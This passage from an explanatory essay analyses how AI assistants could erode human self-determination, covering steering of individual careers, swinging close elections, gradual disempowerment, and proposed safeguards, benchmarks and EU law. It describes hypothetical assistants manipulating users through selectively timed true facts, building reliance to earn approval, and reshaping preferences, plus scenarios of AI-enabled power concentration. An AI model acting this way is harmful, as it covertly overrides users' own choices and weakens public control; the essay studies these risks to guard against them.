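Individuals can relearn most things. If the Polish doctors did get worse, a few months without AI might well restore their skills, and a driver can learn his way around a city by switching off the navigation app. Krook warns that recovery might take a long time, and points out that Spears needed 13 years to end her conservatorship. The comparison fails because a court order, not a lack of skill, was holding her back.

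Relearning is harder for a society, because it can lose skills without anyone forgetting them. Krook cites research on jobs in more than 160 countries that found technology since the 1950s had greatly reduced the number of skilled craft jobs in manufacturing. Workers then had fewer places to learn the crafts. Similarly, if law firms stopped hiring trainees because AI did their work, every experienced lawyer might stay excellent until retirement, but nobody would replace them.

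AI could also make recovery easier than Russell suggests. When a craft died out in the past, the knowledge of how to practise it was often lost. But an AI that had taken over the work of lawyers could probably also teach law, and Kestin and colleagues' results suggest that it might do so very efficiently. A society that wanted a lost skill back could then relearn it from AI.

Lost motivation is harder to reverse than lost skill. Daniel's assistant might be the best teacher in the world, and might even offer to show him how to compare two jobs, but he would have to want to learn. He could instead read its recommendation in ten seconds, and it would probably be better than anything he could come up with after a month of lessons.

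## Could the loss become general and permanent?

A society could contain many people like Ruth and Daniel and still govern itself. AI would end human self-determination only if the loss reached most people, or at least the decisions they make together, and they could not reverse it. History seems to count against this. Parents, preachers, advertisers and governments have tried for thousands of years to shape what others want, often very skilfully, yet people still leave their churches, vote out their governments and marry against their parents' advice.

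### What is different about AI

AI can tailor its influence to each person, but so can a mother who has known her son for 20 years, and she can probably predict his reactions better than any digital twin in the experiments so far. Personal information also added little to AI's persuasiveness in the largest trials. Tailoring alone is therefore a weak reason to think that AI would affect self-determination more than mothers have.

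Another possible difference is that an assistant could be with someone all day, every day. Families, monasteries and cults have also had this constant contact with people. A cult leader may decide whom his followers see, what they read and when they sleep, and some followers lose most of their self-determination. The objection is therefore wrong that human influence never does this. Most people have escaped it because few join cults and most children leave home.

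An assistant could stay with someone from childhood to old age. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in the International AI Safety Report that at least 700 million people use leading AI systems each week. They also cite OpenAI's finding that about 0.15% of weekly ChatGPT users show possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to it. With 700 million weekly users, that would be roughly a million people.

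An AI company could send a different message to each of its millions of users without employing anyone who might object to what it said. A broadcaster can also reach millions of people, but only by sending everyone the same programme, which they can discuss and criticise together. A church or ruling party can adapt its message to each household, but it needs thousands of priests or officials to do so, and they have opinions of their own. East Germany's secret police had about 90,000 staff and well over 100,000 informers for 16 million people, and still failed to prevent the protests of 1989.

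People can also usually study whoever is influencing them. Children learn which of their parents' threats are empty, and voters can look up what a politician promised last time. Ruth sees only what her assistant shows her, so she can't compare it with what the assistant would have shown someone else. Outside experts can't study the assistant much better than she can. Bengio and colleagues report that AI companies disclose little about their training data and have more capable systems than the ones they release, and that nobody can yet reliably explain why a model produces a particular output.

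In one way, though, an AI is easier to study than a person. In an afternoon, an auditor with full access to Ruth's assistant could test how it advises a thousand slightly different users, clearing its memory after each one. Nobody could test a priest this way, because he would remember the earlier parishioners. Whether people can study an AI therefore depends largely on who has access to it, and laws can change who has access.

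| | Tailored | Constantly present | Reaches millions | Hard to study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parent | Yes | During childhood | No | No |
| Cult leader | Yes | Yes | No | Somewhat |
| Broadcaster | No | No | Yes | No |
| AI assistant | Yes | Possibly | Yes | Yes, without access |

The failures of human influencers are weak evidence about whether AI would fail, because an AI assistant could combine advantages that humans have had only separately. But the combination would matter only if AI's influence were strong or persistent enough, and single conversations with persuasive AI have had little lasting effect.

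### Power that nobody uses

Suppose Ruth's assistant could steer her into almost any career, but the company has never wanted it to. The Irish philosopher Philip Pettit would say she has already lost some of her freedom. In *Republicanism* (1997), he argues that people are free when nobody has the power to interfere in their choices at will. His best-known example is a slave with a kindly master. The master never gives an order, so the slave spends each day as he likes, but only because the master lets him.

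Pettit calls this condition domination. In his view, interference doesn't always involve domination. A tax law interferes with people's choices, but it need not dominate them if it has to reflect their interests and they can challenge it. Bales borrows a similar case from the philosopher Amy Allen. A basketball coach decides how his players train and who plays where, but they have agreed to this and he does it for their benefit, so he has power over them without dominating them.

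On this account, the loss could become general before anyone had been steered. A company whose assistant could steer a hundred million people would dominate all of them, even if the assistant only ever helped them book flights. Bales cites Robert Sparrow's argument that people should want to avoid being under even a friendly AI's power. Bales thinks it fairly clear that AI systems would dominate people in this sense if they controlled armies and economies and nothing forced them to consider human interests.

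Critics such as Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer object that power threatens freedom only to the extent that someone is likely to use it. Almost any adult could knock over a frail man in the street, but the man is free to walk there if nobody is going to. Pettit replies that a slave can make interference less likely by flattering his master, and it would be odd to say the flattery had made him freer. The critics answer that the slave has lost an option, because he can't both speak his mind and do as he pleases.

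Ruth doesn't flatter her assistant, because she has no idea what it could do. Whether she has self-determination depends on why the company leaves her alone. She has it for now if the company has no interest in her career, but not if the company is ready to step in whenever she leans towards a job it dislikes, as in the earlier case of the guaranteed outcome.

Self-determination can survive while such power goes unused, but it is insecure. The insecurity grows with time because the companies holding the power change hands. If each new owner had an independent 10% chance of deciding to use it, the chance that at least one of ten owners would do so would be about 65%.

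### Small pushes and large votes

A company can control what people choose together with very little influence over each of them. Suppose 10,001 people vote for one of two candidates, and each independently has a 50% chance of choosing either. The candidates will get about 5,000 votes each, give or take about 50. Now suppose an AI raises everyone's chance of voting for the first candidate to 51%. She can expect about 100 extra votes, twice the typical random variation. If $n$ is the number of voters and $p$ is each voter's chance of choosing her, then

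$$P(\text{she wins}) \approx \Phi\left(2\sqrt{n}\,\left(p-\tfrac{1}{2}\right)\right) = \Phi(2) \approx 0.98$$

where $\Phi$ gives the share of a bell curve that lies below a certain number of standard deviations. Her chance of winning has gone from 50% to about 98%, although only about one voter in a hundred has changed sides. In a larger electorate, an even weaker push would be enough. With a million voters, raising each person's chance by a tenth of a percentage point would have the same effect.

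Assuming that voters decide independently makes elections look easier to control than they are. A scandal or a recession can move many voters in the same direction. If such events typically shifted each voter's chance of backing the candidate by about three points one way or the other, the one-point push would raise the candidate's chance of winning only to about 63%, and reaching 98% would take a push of about six points. A larger electorate would hardly make the result easier to control, because shared swings don't average out.

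A rival campaign would weaken the effect further. The table assumes that the rival pushes everyone 0.8 points in the other direction.

| | Independent voters | Voters with shared swings |
|---|---|---|
| No campaign | 50% | 50% |
| One-point push | 98% | 63% |
| One-point push against the rival | 66% | 53% |

The calculation also assumes a close race. If each voter began with a 45% chance of choosing the candidate, a one-point push would raise her chance of winning from about 5% to about 9%, even with shared swings. Weak influence can decide what a divided public does, but it can rarely override a clear majority.

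Controlling one election is also much easier than controlling a series. A company with a 98% chance of getting the result it wants in each election would get it ten times in a row about 80% of the time, while one with a 63% chance would do so about 1% of the time. But whoever wins the first election might change the rules for the next, so the company may not need to succeed ten times.

Equally strong rivals would bring the odds back to 50%, but voters might still not regain control. If two campaigns each moved people by ten points and one then became a tenth more effective, it would gain a full point. The result could then depend more on which side had the better AI than on what voters thought about hospitals or rents.

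### Why past losses ended

Many societies have lost control of their own affairs and later regained it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that this was possible because rulers, companies and ideologies always needed people. Dictators need soldiers and police, who can refuse orders or stand aside while others overthrow the regime. Employers need workers, who can strike. An ideology that ruins the communities that believe in it tends to disappear with them.

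People also influence their institutions on purpose, for example by voting or boycotting a company. Kulveit and colleagues think institutions' dependence on people may matter even more, but is easy to overlook because nobody has ever lived without it. In the United States, labour has received about 60% of national income for more than a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. Businesses therefore have to pay people and sell them what they want.

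AI could end powerful people's dependence on everyone else without a coup or a malicious machine. A company that replaced its staff with cheaper AI would undercut companies that didn't. A state that relied on human analysts and officers might fall behind its enemies. Each decision to replace people with AI could make sense to those making it, but together these decisions would leave most people with nothing that anyone powerful needed.

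Kulveit and colleagues compare the result to states funded by oil revenue. Such governments need less tax from their citizens and can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite, so they have less reason to listen to everyone else. A government funded by taxes from AI companies might be in the same position. If AI also did the work of its police and soldiers, it would have no human forces who could refuse an order.

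The remaining human institutions might not be able to correct the others, because fixing one problem can make another worse. Suppose AI takes most jobs, and the government taxes AI's owners to pay everyone a generous income. People would no longer be poor, but they would depend for everything on a government that needed very little from them. Companies that profited from AI could also use their money to influence laws and public opinion in ways that made them more money.

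This argument probably overstates how much political power depends on being useful. Norway gets a lot of money from oil and has remained a democracy, perhaps because it already had strong institutions when it found the oil. Pensioners do little paid work, yet politicians in many countries are afraid to offend them because they vote. But their votes count because human officials, judges and soldiers respect the result. If AI did those jobs too, whoever controlled the AI would decide whether votes still counted.

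None of this requires steering, though steering could make it harder to stop. People who notice what is happening could vote for laws that keep them in charge, but an AI company able to influence a close election would have good reason to use that influence against those laws.

### Power over people and power to act

Steering and gradual disempowerment involve different kinds of power. Bales distinguishes power over people, the ability to get them to do things they otherwise wouldn't, from power to act, the ability to do a wide range of things. People who are dominated necessarily lose out, but one party can gain power to act without anyone else losing it. For example, a researcher who cures cancer becomes richer and more capable, and so do the patients who recover.

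AI could therefore become powerful without making people powerless. An AI's growing power to act would harm people only in certain ways, such as by using up land or energy they need, or by giving it power over them. Bales thinks the most extreme outcomes are likely only if AI systems have goals with no natural limit. Taking over a country would do little to help a trading system advise on one trade in the next minute, but it might help a system built to make as much money as possible, forever.

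Bales also distinguishes people losing the power to build good lives from humanity losing influence over where civilisation goes, which he calls disenfranchisement. The second could happen without the first. In one of his scenarios, people keep control of most of Earth's resources and run a flourishing society there, while AI systems build a civilisation across the rest of the galaxy. Ruth could choose her own career in that world, but neither she nor anyone else would have a say in most of what happened.

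He doesn't count shaping people's beliefs and preferences as disenfranchisement, though he thinks it raises similar issues. If an AI determines what people want, they have lost their self-determination, even if they still make the decisions and so formally influence the future.

Power over people is useful only while they have something to offer or could cause trouble. Bales points out that weak AI systems couldn't dominate people, while very advanced ones might have little to gain from people's work and little to fear from their anger. Any domination by AI might therefore be temporary, and AI might afterwards leave people alone.

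But being left alone would restore only part of what they had lost. An AI that no longer needed people would have no reason to steer Ruth's career or friendships, so she might direct her own life again. By then, however, the economy and the state might not depend on people either, which is the situation that worries Kulveit and colleagues most. Humanity could be left alone without regaining any control over its future.

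### When a loss becomes an existential catastrophe

An existential catastrophe either destroys humanity's long-term potential or drastically and permanently reduces it. Extinction is the clearest example, but people don't have to die for one to happen. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, an analysis from October 2026, count permanent disempowerment as another, even if people remain numerous and prosperous. Their account sets several conditions:

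- People have lost meaningful influence over the long-term direction of civilisation, and not just over some decisions or in some countries.
- They have no realistic way to get it back, and never will have one.
- The loss is serious enough to destroy or drastically reduce what humanity could have become.

A society that depends on AI, or hands decisions to it for a while, hasn't necessarily lost self-determination. Sienicki and Sienicki think people can have meaningful influence without supervising everything AI does. A society can let AI run its power stations, hospitals and courts, as long as it can still challenge the AI's decisions and change its goals. Whether a loss is serious enough to count also depends on values, because people disagree about which kinds of influence matter.

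Sienicki and Sienicki separate how much influence people have now from how likely they are to avoid losing it permanently. A country under foreign occupation may have almost no influence today but an excellent chance of regaining it within a decade, while a comfortable democracy may have a great deal of influence but poor prospects of keeping it if its young people are losing the ability and the wish to run it. Evidence that people have little control now, or that they have failed to recover it so far, therefore can't establish that the loss is permanent.

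Even a small chance of recovery in each generation would make permanent loss unlikely, unless that chance kept shrinking. Suppose humanity lost its self-determination, but each generation had a 10% chance of winning it back. The chance that the loss would last for 20 generations is about 12% (0.9²⁰), and it would keep falling towards zero over later generations. Now suppose the chance of recovery halved with every generation, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, because fewer people remembered how to govern themselves or wanted to. The chance that humanity would never recover is then about 81%.

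A permanent loss therefore requires something that keeps reducing the chance of recovery. Enfeeblement or AI police that get better at preventing revolts could do this. Steering might too, if an AI could keep people from wanting to change anything. A company's having a lot of influence for 50 years would not be enough alone.

### Reasons to doubt that it would happen

Competition for power among AI systems might prevent any one of them from controlling people. Bales notes that people might be able to ally with some systems against others, and that help from even a weaker AI could narrow the gap between them and the stronger systems. This argument is strong when the rivals disagree about a subject, such as where Ruth should work.

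But rivals share some interests. Every company that sells an assistant gains when people consult assistants more, and most would probably prefer weaker regulation, so their influence on those subjects would add up. Rival assistants may also differ less than their number suggests. Bengio and colleagues report that a few models underlie products that affect billions of people, and that separately developed models seem to process information in similar ways.

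People also learn to resist. Most now delete obvious scam emails, and many know that social media can be addictive. Kulveit and colleagues call such defences cultural "antibodies", but warn that they develop slowly and that AI could produce new kinds of influence faster than people learn to recognise the old ones. People learned about email scams fairly easily because victims lost money and complained. Ruth is happy in her new job, so she has no reason to complain, and her friends don't learn from her experience how to recognise this kind of influence.

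Resisting takes effort, too. Bengio and colleagues describe a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people used AI suggestions to label data. They were less likely to correct the AI's mistakes if doing so took extra work, or if they had a favourable view of AI. If people trust their assistants more as the assistants improve, they may become less likely to notice when advice occasionally serves someone else's interests.

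A personal AI that worked only for its user could take over some of this effort. Ruth might have a second assistant that read everything the first one showed her and pointed out that she had seen nine cheerful posts about insurance and none about its long hours. This could make people much harder to steer than they are today. It would work only if the second assistant really served her interests, which would be as hard for her to check as it was with the first.

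A different objection is that AI can't take away much of humanity's control over its future, because humanity has little control to begin with. Nobody chose today's climate, or decided in advance what cars would do to cities or what smartphones would do to childhood. These changes came from billions of separate decisions, competition between companies and countries, and luck.

There is a lot of truth in this, but people have had some control. They eradicated smallpox, for example, and banned many of the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. AI might also give them more control by helping them foresee the effects of their decisions and reach agreements that are now too complicated to negotiate. Bales's definition of disenfranchisement compares people's influence with what they would otherwise have had, so it covers the loss of influence they have not yet gained. In the same way,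 a child who has never run her own life loses a great deal if someone makes sure she never will.

A future that someone else directs could also be harder to change than one that nobody directs. When change comes from competition and luck, people can often slow it down or adapt to it once they see what is happening. But an AI or a company steering them towards a particular result could respond to each attempt to change course.

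### What experts and the evidence say

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the survey of 272 experts mentioned earlier, asked about 24 risks over the five years to 2030. The experts rated only risks in their own fields, and 127 of them claimed expertise in "loss of human agency and autonomy". They gave ratings in three rounds, and between rounds they saw each other's anonymous reasons so that they could reconsider.

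The experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* gave each of 24 risks at least a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, even if governments and companies took pragmatic steps to reduce the dangers. Only five risks stayed above 10% in that scenario, and loss of agency wasn't one of them, so its chance must be between about 5% and 10%. It also wasn't among the five risks that the experts expected to be most severe, which were dangerous AI capabilities, competition between developers, weapons and cyberattacks, the centralisation of power, and false information.

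That is high for a five-year period, but it isn't an estimate of the chance that AI will end self-determination. The experts could count an outcome as catastrophic if it killed more than a million people, cost more than $100 billion or led to the global collapse of democracy, even if it wasn't permanent. They also used a broad definition of lost agency. The researchers warn that specialists in AI risk may be more worried than other people, and that the percentages describe experts' beliefs rather than measured frequencies.

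The survey gives more reason for concern about the centralisation of power, one possible cause of the loss. The experts put the chance of it leading to a catastrophe at 18% if governments and companies carried on as they were, and still at 11% if they took pragmatic steps. One expert explained that the organisations developing AI are often the best placed to benefit from it, which makes their advantage hard to reverse by technical means.

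Bengio and colleagues are more cautious. They acknowledge that small losses of autonomy could build up across economic, political and social systems and cause much wider effects, but call this possibility "highly speculative". Researchers have no agreed definition of autonomy for people who use AI, and companies give them little data on real conversations. Few studies have followed users for long, and nobody has a good method for measuring effects on a whole society.

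A lack of evidence for a general loss is therefore only weak evidence against it. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that governments could start measuring things such as AI's share of the economy, the proportion of major corporate decisions that AI makes, and how complicated laws have become. These figures might show that institutions need people less than they used to. But they would show almost no sign of steering, because Ruth still earns a salary, signs her own contracts and votes.

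## What would AI that protects self-determination do differently?

Suppose Ruth asks an assistant with no ties to any insurance firm whether she should leave her job at the school. Any answer may affect what she does. A list of the pension benefits she would lose might lead her to stay, and a question about what she enjoys might lead her to leave. Even if the assistant refuses to answer, she may take the refusal as a hint that leaving would be reckless.

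It would be careless for the assistant to avoid steering her by never trying to foresee her reactions. If a blunt "yes" would make her resign tonight, with no savings and no other job, a good assistant should take that into account, as a doctor thinks about how a frightened patient will take bad news. An assistant that protects self-determination therefore still has to predict and influence people, so it needs a way to tell which influence is acceptable.

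### The same answer for everyone

In *Free to Optimize*, Yudkowsky notes that when courts follow earlier decisions, the law is predictable and people can plan. He suggests that a very powerful AI could help people in a similar way, by improving the rules of the world they live in, keeping those rules stable and easy to understand, and otherwise leaving people alone. People wouldn't plead with the AI for exceptions, just as they don't pray to gravity to spare their aeroplanes, because they would know that the rules don't adapt to individuals.

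An assistant built on this idea might give everyone who asked about leaving a job the same questions and the same facts about notice, pay and pensions, whatever it expected them to do. It couldn't hold back a post until a Sunday night. Ruth, Tom and Aisha would react differently to the same answer, so their decisions would depend on what they cared about, and they could discuss it with each other.

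But a company could still choose a rule because of the results it would produce. Suppose 10,000 teachers ask about leaving teaching, and 30% would leave after reading one version of the answer and 34% after reading another. A company that wants more analysts could publish the second version, and about 400 more teachers would leave. The company couldn't choose which teachers left, but someone trying to swing an election wouldn't need to choose which voters changed their votes. Whoever writes the rules therefore has a lot of power, although everyone else can at least read them and object.

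One reader of Yudkowsky's post objected that the rules people want may be too complicated to apply without intelligence. "Give a balanced answer" is an example, because an assistant has to work out what balance means for Ruth. Someone replied that judges also reason in complicated ways, yet people can predict them because people and judges think alike. The same person conceded that minds smarter than ours would be harder to predict.

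### Keeping futures open

Mitelut and colleagues want AI systems to preserve people's future capacity to act as a goal in its own right, separate from doing what people ask. Their formula gives each goal $g_i$ open to a person a score $f(g_i)$, which reflects how much the goal would add to her well-being and how able she is to achieve it. The value of an action $a$ for her agency is then

$$K'(a) = \sum_i U_i(a)\, f(g_i \text{ after } a)$$

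where $U_i(a)$ is 1 if the action leaves the goal's score as high as before, and some other number $\zeta_i$ if the score falls. The AI adds this to its estimate of how much people would approve of the action, and picks the action with the highest total. A broader version includes the goals of everyone the action affects.

Suppose teaching scores 6 for Ruth and insurance scores 4. An enthusiastic push towards insurance would lower teaching to 2 and raise insurance to 9, while a plain list of facts would leave teaching at 6 and raise insurance to 4.5. The push has the higher total, 11 against 10.5. If $\zeta$ is 0.5, the push's total falls to 0.5 × 2 + 9 = 10, so the assistant would give her the facts.

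Taken literally, though, the formula has a flaw, because it multiplies what remains of a goal instead of what the goal has lost. If teaching fell from 6 to 5.9, it would count as 2.95, so the assistant would avoid telling Ruth almost anything discouraging about her job. Multiplying the loss would fix this, but the assistant would still resist her leaving, because leaving makes it harder to go back. It could also steer her into staying, since staying closes off none of her options. Mitelut and colleagues present the formula as a high-level framework, not a finished design.

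They also argue that AI systems must increasingly judge these effects, because people can feel in control when they are not. An assistant with the wrong idea of Ruth's well-being would then protect the wrong goals. They accept that calculating the effects on everyone may be impossible, and suggest starting from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. The declaration includes the right to free choice of employment, but a well-timed post doesn't obviously violate that right.

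Their simulations also tested two ways of limiting an AI's influence. A person repeatedly chose among four options that were equally rewarding in the long run, while an AI slightly raised the value of whichever option it estimated the person valued most. This weak but steady push drastically changed people's goals, until one option dominated. Holding the AI to the person's starting values reduced this narrowing but did not prevent it.

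The options survived better when the researchers set a hard limit on how much the AI could change the options' value. The researchers call this result trivial, and it comes from a test of the limit, not of the formula. The simulations therefore give some support for capping an AI's influence, but none for the idea that an AI could calculate human agency well enough to protect it.

### Rewarding options and power

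A simpler approach is to reward an AI for leaving people more options. Mitelut and colleagues describe a 2021 proposal by Franzmeyer and colleagues in which one AI agent learns to help another without knowing the other agent's goals. It does this by maximising the number of states the other agent can reach.

If Ruth asked such an assistant about leaving her job, it might suggest unpaid leave, because she could try insurance and still return. It would warn her against a contract with a heavy penalty for resigning. But it might count ten similar insurance jobs as worth more than one job at a school she loves, and it would treat any lasting commitment as a loss. Its advice would depend heavily on who decides what counts as a separate option. An assistant can also steer someone without removing any options. Ruth could have turned down the insurance job at every stage, so the assistant that steered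 her there might have scored very well.

Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, measures power differently, as what a person can guarantee for herself whatever her adviser says. In his model, she follows the advice a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the time and otherwise does what she would have done anyway. That fraction changes with each conversation:

$$\varepsilon_{t+1} = (1-\delta)\,\varepsilon_t + \eta\,(1-\varepsilon_t)$$

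Here $\eta$ is how much a message builds reliance and $\delta$ is how quickly reliance fades. Suppose Ruth starts by following advice 10% of the time and $\eta$ is 0.05. If her reliance never fades, she will follow advice about 58% of the time after 15 conversations and 93% after 50. If $\delta$ is also 0.05, her reliance levels off at 50%.

A message can build reliance even when it recommends what the person was going to do anyway. If Ruth has already decided to stay in her job and the assistant warmly agrees, her decision doesn't change, but the assistant gains influence over her next one. Someone who checked each message separately for its effect on her choices wouldn't notice this.

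Oberman proves that an adviser rewarded for approval in each round will build reliance if it gives enough weight to future rewards. In one example, the best strategy builds reliance in sessions of 16 rounds but never in sessions of 15. An externally set cap on influence limits how much of her guarantee a person can lose, and wiping the adviser's memory often enough removes its incentive to build reliance. Neither measure undoes steering that has already happened. An assistant that kept forgetting Ruth's circumstances would also give her worse career advice.

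Whoever set the cap would have to decide how much reliance is too much. That is hard because this measure of power falls even when Ruth follows a wise friend, since the friend could mislead her. Oberman's overall index of loss gives credit for benevolent advice, but the model leaves out changes in what Ruth wants and the possibility that she might use the advice to form a different plan of her own.

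### No credit for changing what people want

Developers could instead change what they reward. A system trained on approval can gain by changing the person who approves, as Bob's feed did with conspiracy theories. To remove this gain, developers could judge each outcome by what the person would have wanted without the system's influence. If a message $m$ leads to an outcome $o_m$, $U_m$ is how Ruth rates outcomes after the message and $U_0$ is how she would have rated them without it, then

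$$\text{ordinary credit} = U_m(o_m) \qquad \text{revised credit} = U_0(o_m)$$

Suppose Ruth would rate teaching at 6 and insurance at 5 if the assistant didn't influence her preferences. After months of posts about free evenings, she would rate insurance at 9. Ordinary training would give the assistant 9 points for getting her into insurance. The revised version would give it 5, less than the 6 it would get if she stayed in teaching, so it would gain nothing by changing her preferences.

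But the system could still change Ruth's tastes as a side effect, because it would not be forbidden to do so, only left unrewarded for it. It could also steer her into whichever job her existing wishes favoured by showing her any selection of true facts, without letting her weigh the alternatives. And it would earn no reward for a good conversation in which she realised that she had only become a teacher to please her mother.

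Someone has to decide which of Ruth's changes count as learning and which as the assistant's doing. Estimating $U_0$ also requires a response model to forecast how she would have developed without the assistant. If she had used the assistant since childhood, it would be hard to say what she would be like without it, just as it is hard to choose which hypothetical histories should count towards someone's legitimate decision.

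A more modest approach would limit what an assistant uses its forecasts for. It could predict whether Ruth will understand an explanation of her pension, or whether she is about to resign in a panic, but it could not choose which facts to show her based on which job they would lead her to take. These uses are hard to separate, since calming her down may also change her decision. But the limit would still stop the assistant from holding back the salaries article to avoid putting her off insurance.

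### Disempowerment in real conversations

*Who's in Charge?* offers evidence of how often assistants already undermine people's judgement. The researchers used AI to classify 1.5 million conversations held on Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer service, between 12 and 19 December 2025. They regard someone as disempowered to the extent that her beliefs are inaccurate, her value judgements don't reflect her own values, or her actions don't fit those values.

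Anthropic illustrates this with a person deciding whether to quit a job. Claude might mislead him about his suitability for other roles or get him to put pay above the creative work he cares about. It might also write him a cover letter that leaves out his real motives, and he might send it unchanged.

Transcripts rarely reveal someone's true values, so the researchers mostly measured whether a conversation had the potential to distort beliefs, values or actions.

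| What the conversation could distort | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgements | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

Moderate or severe potential appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of conversations about education and careers. The researchers found signs of actually distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and of actually distorted actions in 0.018%. They consider these figures lower bounds, since people who regret following advice may never tell the chatbot. More than 95% of the AI's ratings were within one level of a human's, but that is a lenient test on a scale with only four levels.

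Users had mostly asked for the responses they got, with questions such as "what should I do?". They rated conversations with moderate or severe potential to disempower them more favourably than average, but gave lower ratings when they seemed to have acted against their own values. Among rated conversations, those with such potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers couldn't tell whether this was because of changes in Claude, in its users or in who chose to give ratings.

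A study like this would probably miss Ruth's case, because every post she saw was true and she never regretted her decision. The researchers looked at each conversation separately, so they couldn't have seen what an assistant held back for a week. *Situating Vulnerability* (Xu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) argues that harm often develops over the course of a relationship with an AI in which each reply looks fine, and describes decisions gradually moving from the person to the system.

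*ComBodied Agents* (2026) proposes measuring whether repeated help leaves people more or less able to act alone. This could detect enfeeblement, but it would miss a case like Ruth's, because she kept her abilities. An auditor could test for steering by randomly giving copies of an assistant different goals and checking whether users' decisions followed those goals. Like an audit of reward schedules, this test would require the company's cooperation.

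### Testing assistants

*HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) tested 25 models on 3,000 simulated user requests, covering six kinds of behaviour that support human agency. In one set of requests, a user asks the model to make an important decision, such as whether to quit a job, and promises to act on the answer. The user also gives a reason why the model should decide, such as stress.

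A model lost points if it took over the decision. Anthropic's models averaged 59.5%, Google's 42.5%, Meta's 30.3%, OpenAI's 26.1% and xAI's 17.8%. The typical reply expressed some hesitation but still recommended a course of action. Anthropic's models scored highest overall across the six behaviours but lowest on respecting unusual values, such as caring more about palindromes than money.

These models are all from 2025 or earlier, but the *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, published in October 2026, also found relatively low scores on giving information in a way that preserves autonomy and on not taking over users' planning.

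HumanAgencyBench scores one reply to one message. An assistant could ask Ruth thoughtful questions and tell her that only she can decide, while choosing facts to steer her into insurance, and still get full marks. Sturgeon and colleagues warn developers not to train their models to maximise the scores.

### What the law forbids

The Council of Europe's 2019 declaration was an early official statement of the worry. It called on member states to hold public debates about where acceptable persuasion ends, and to consider protections beyond data privacy. Under its description, influence can count as manipulation even if it harms no one, but the declaration isn't binding.

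The European Union's AI Act is binding but narrower. Since February 2025, Article 5(1)(a) has banned companies and others from selling or using an AI system when all of the following are true:

- The system uses subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
- It does so with the aim or effect of materially distorting the behaviour of a person or group.
- It appreciably impairs their ability to make an informed decision.
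- They therefore make a decision they would not otherwise have made.
- This causes them or others significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

The ban covers manipulative techniques as well as deceptive ones, so telling the truth is not a complete defence. The Act's preamble includes techniques that undermine free choice without people noticing, and Ruth didn't know the assistant was timing her posts. But the company could argue that her ability to make an informed decision had improved, because she knew more about insurance than before. It could also point out that, according to the preamble, ordinary lawful advertising is not manipulation in itself. A regulator would have to show that Ruth would otherwise have stayed in teaching. Nobody can observe that for one person, though a randomised comparison could show it for a group of users.

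The article also makes no exception for influence that people welcome. But Ruth likes her new job, so it would be hard to show that she suffered significant harm. The preamble mentions effects on health and financial interests, but not losing control over one's career.

The article would be even harder to apply to steering that is harmless in each individual case. A company that steered 400 teachers into insurance jobs might leave all of them better off. The article also covers harm to other people and groups, so a regulator could point to the pupils left without teachers. If a company decided a close election by steering voters, the regulator would have to argue that this significantly harmed the public, even if no individual voter lost anything.

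Without the harm requirement, the law would apply more easily to Ruth's case, but it might also apply to a charity that shows donors whichever photograph raises the most money. A narrower law could forbid assistants that give personal advice from selecting facts to lead users to a decision that a third party wants. Britain has a similar rule for financial advisers, who generally may not take commission on the investments they recommend. Such a law would stop the company that wanted analysts, but not an assistant that steered Ruth into insurance only because it forecast that she would be more satisfied there.
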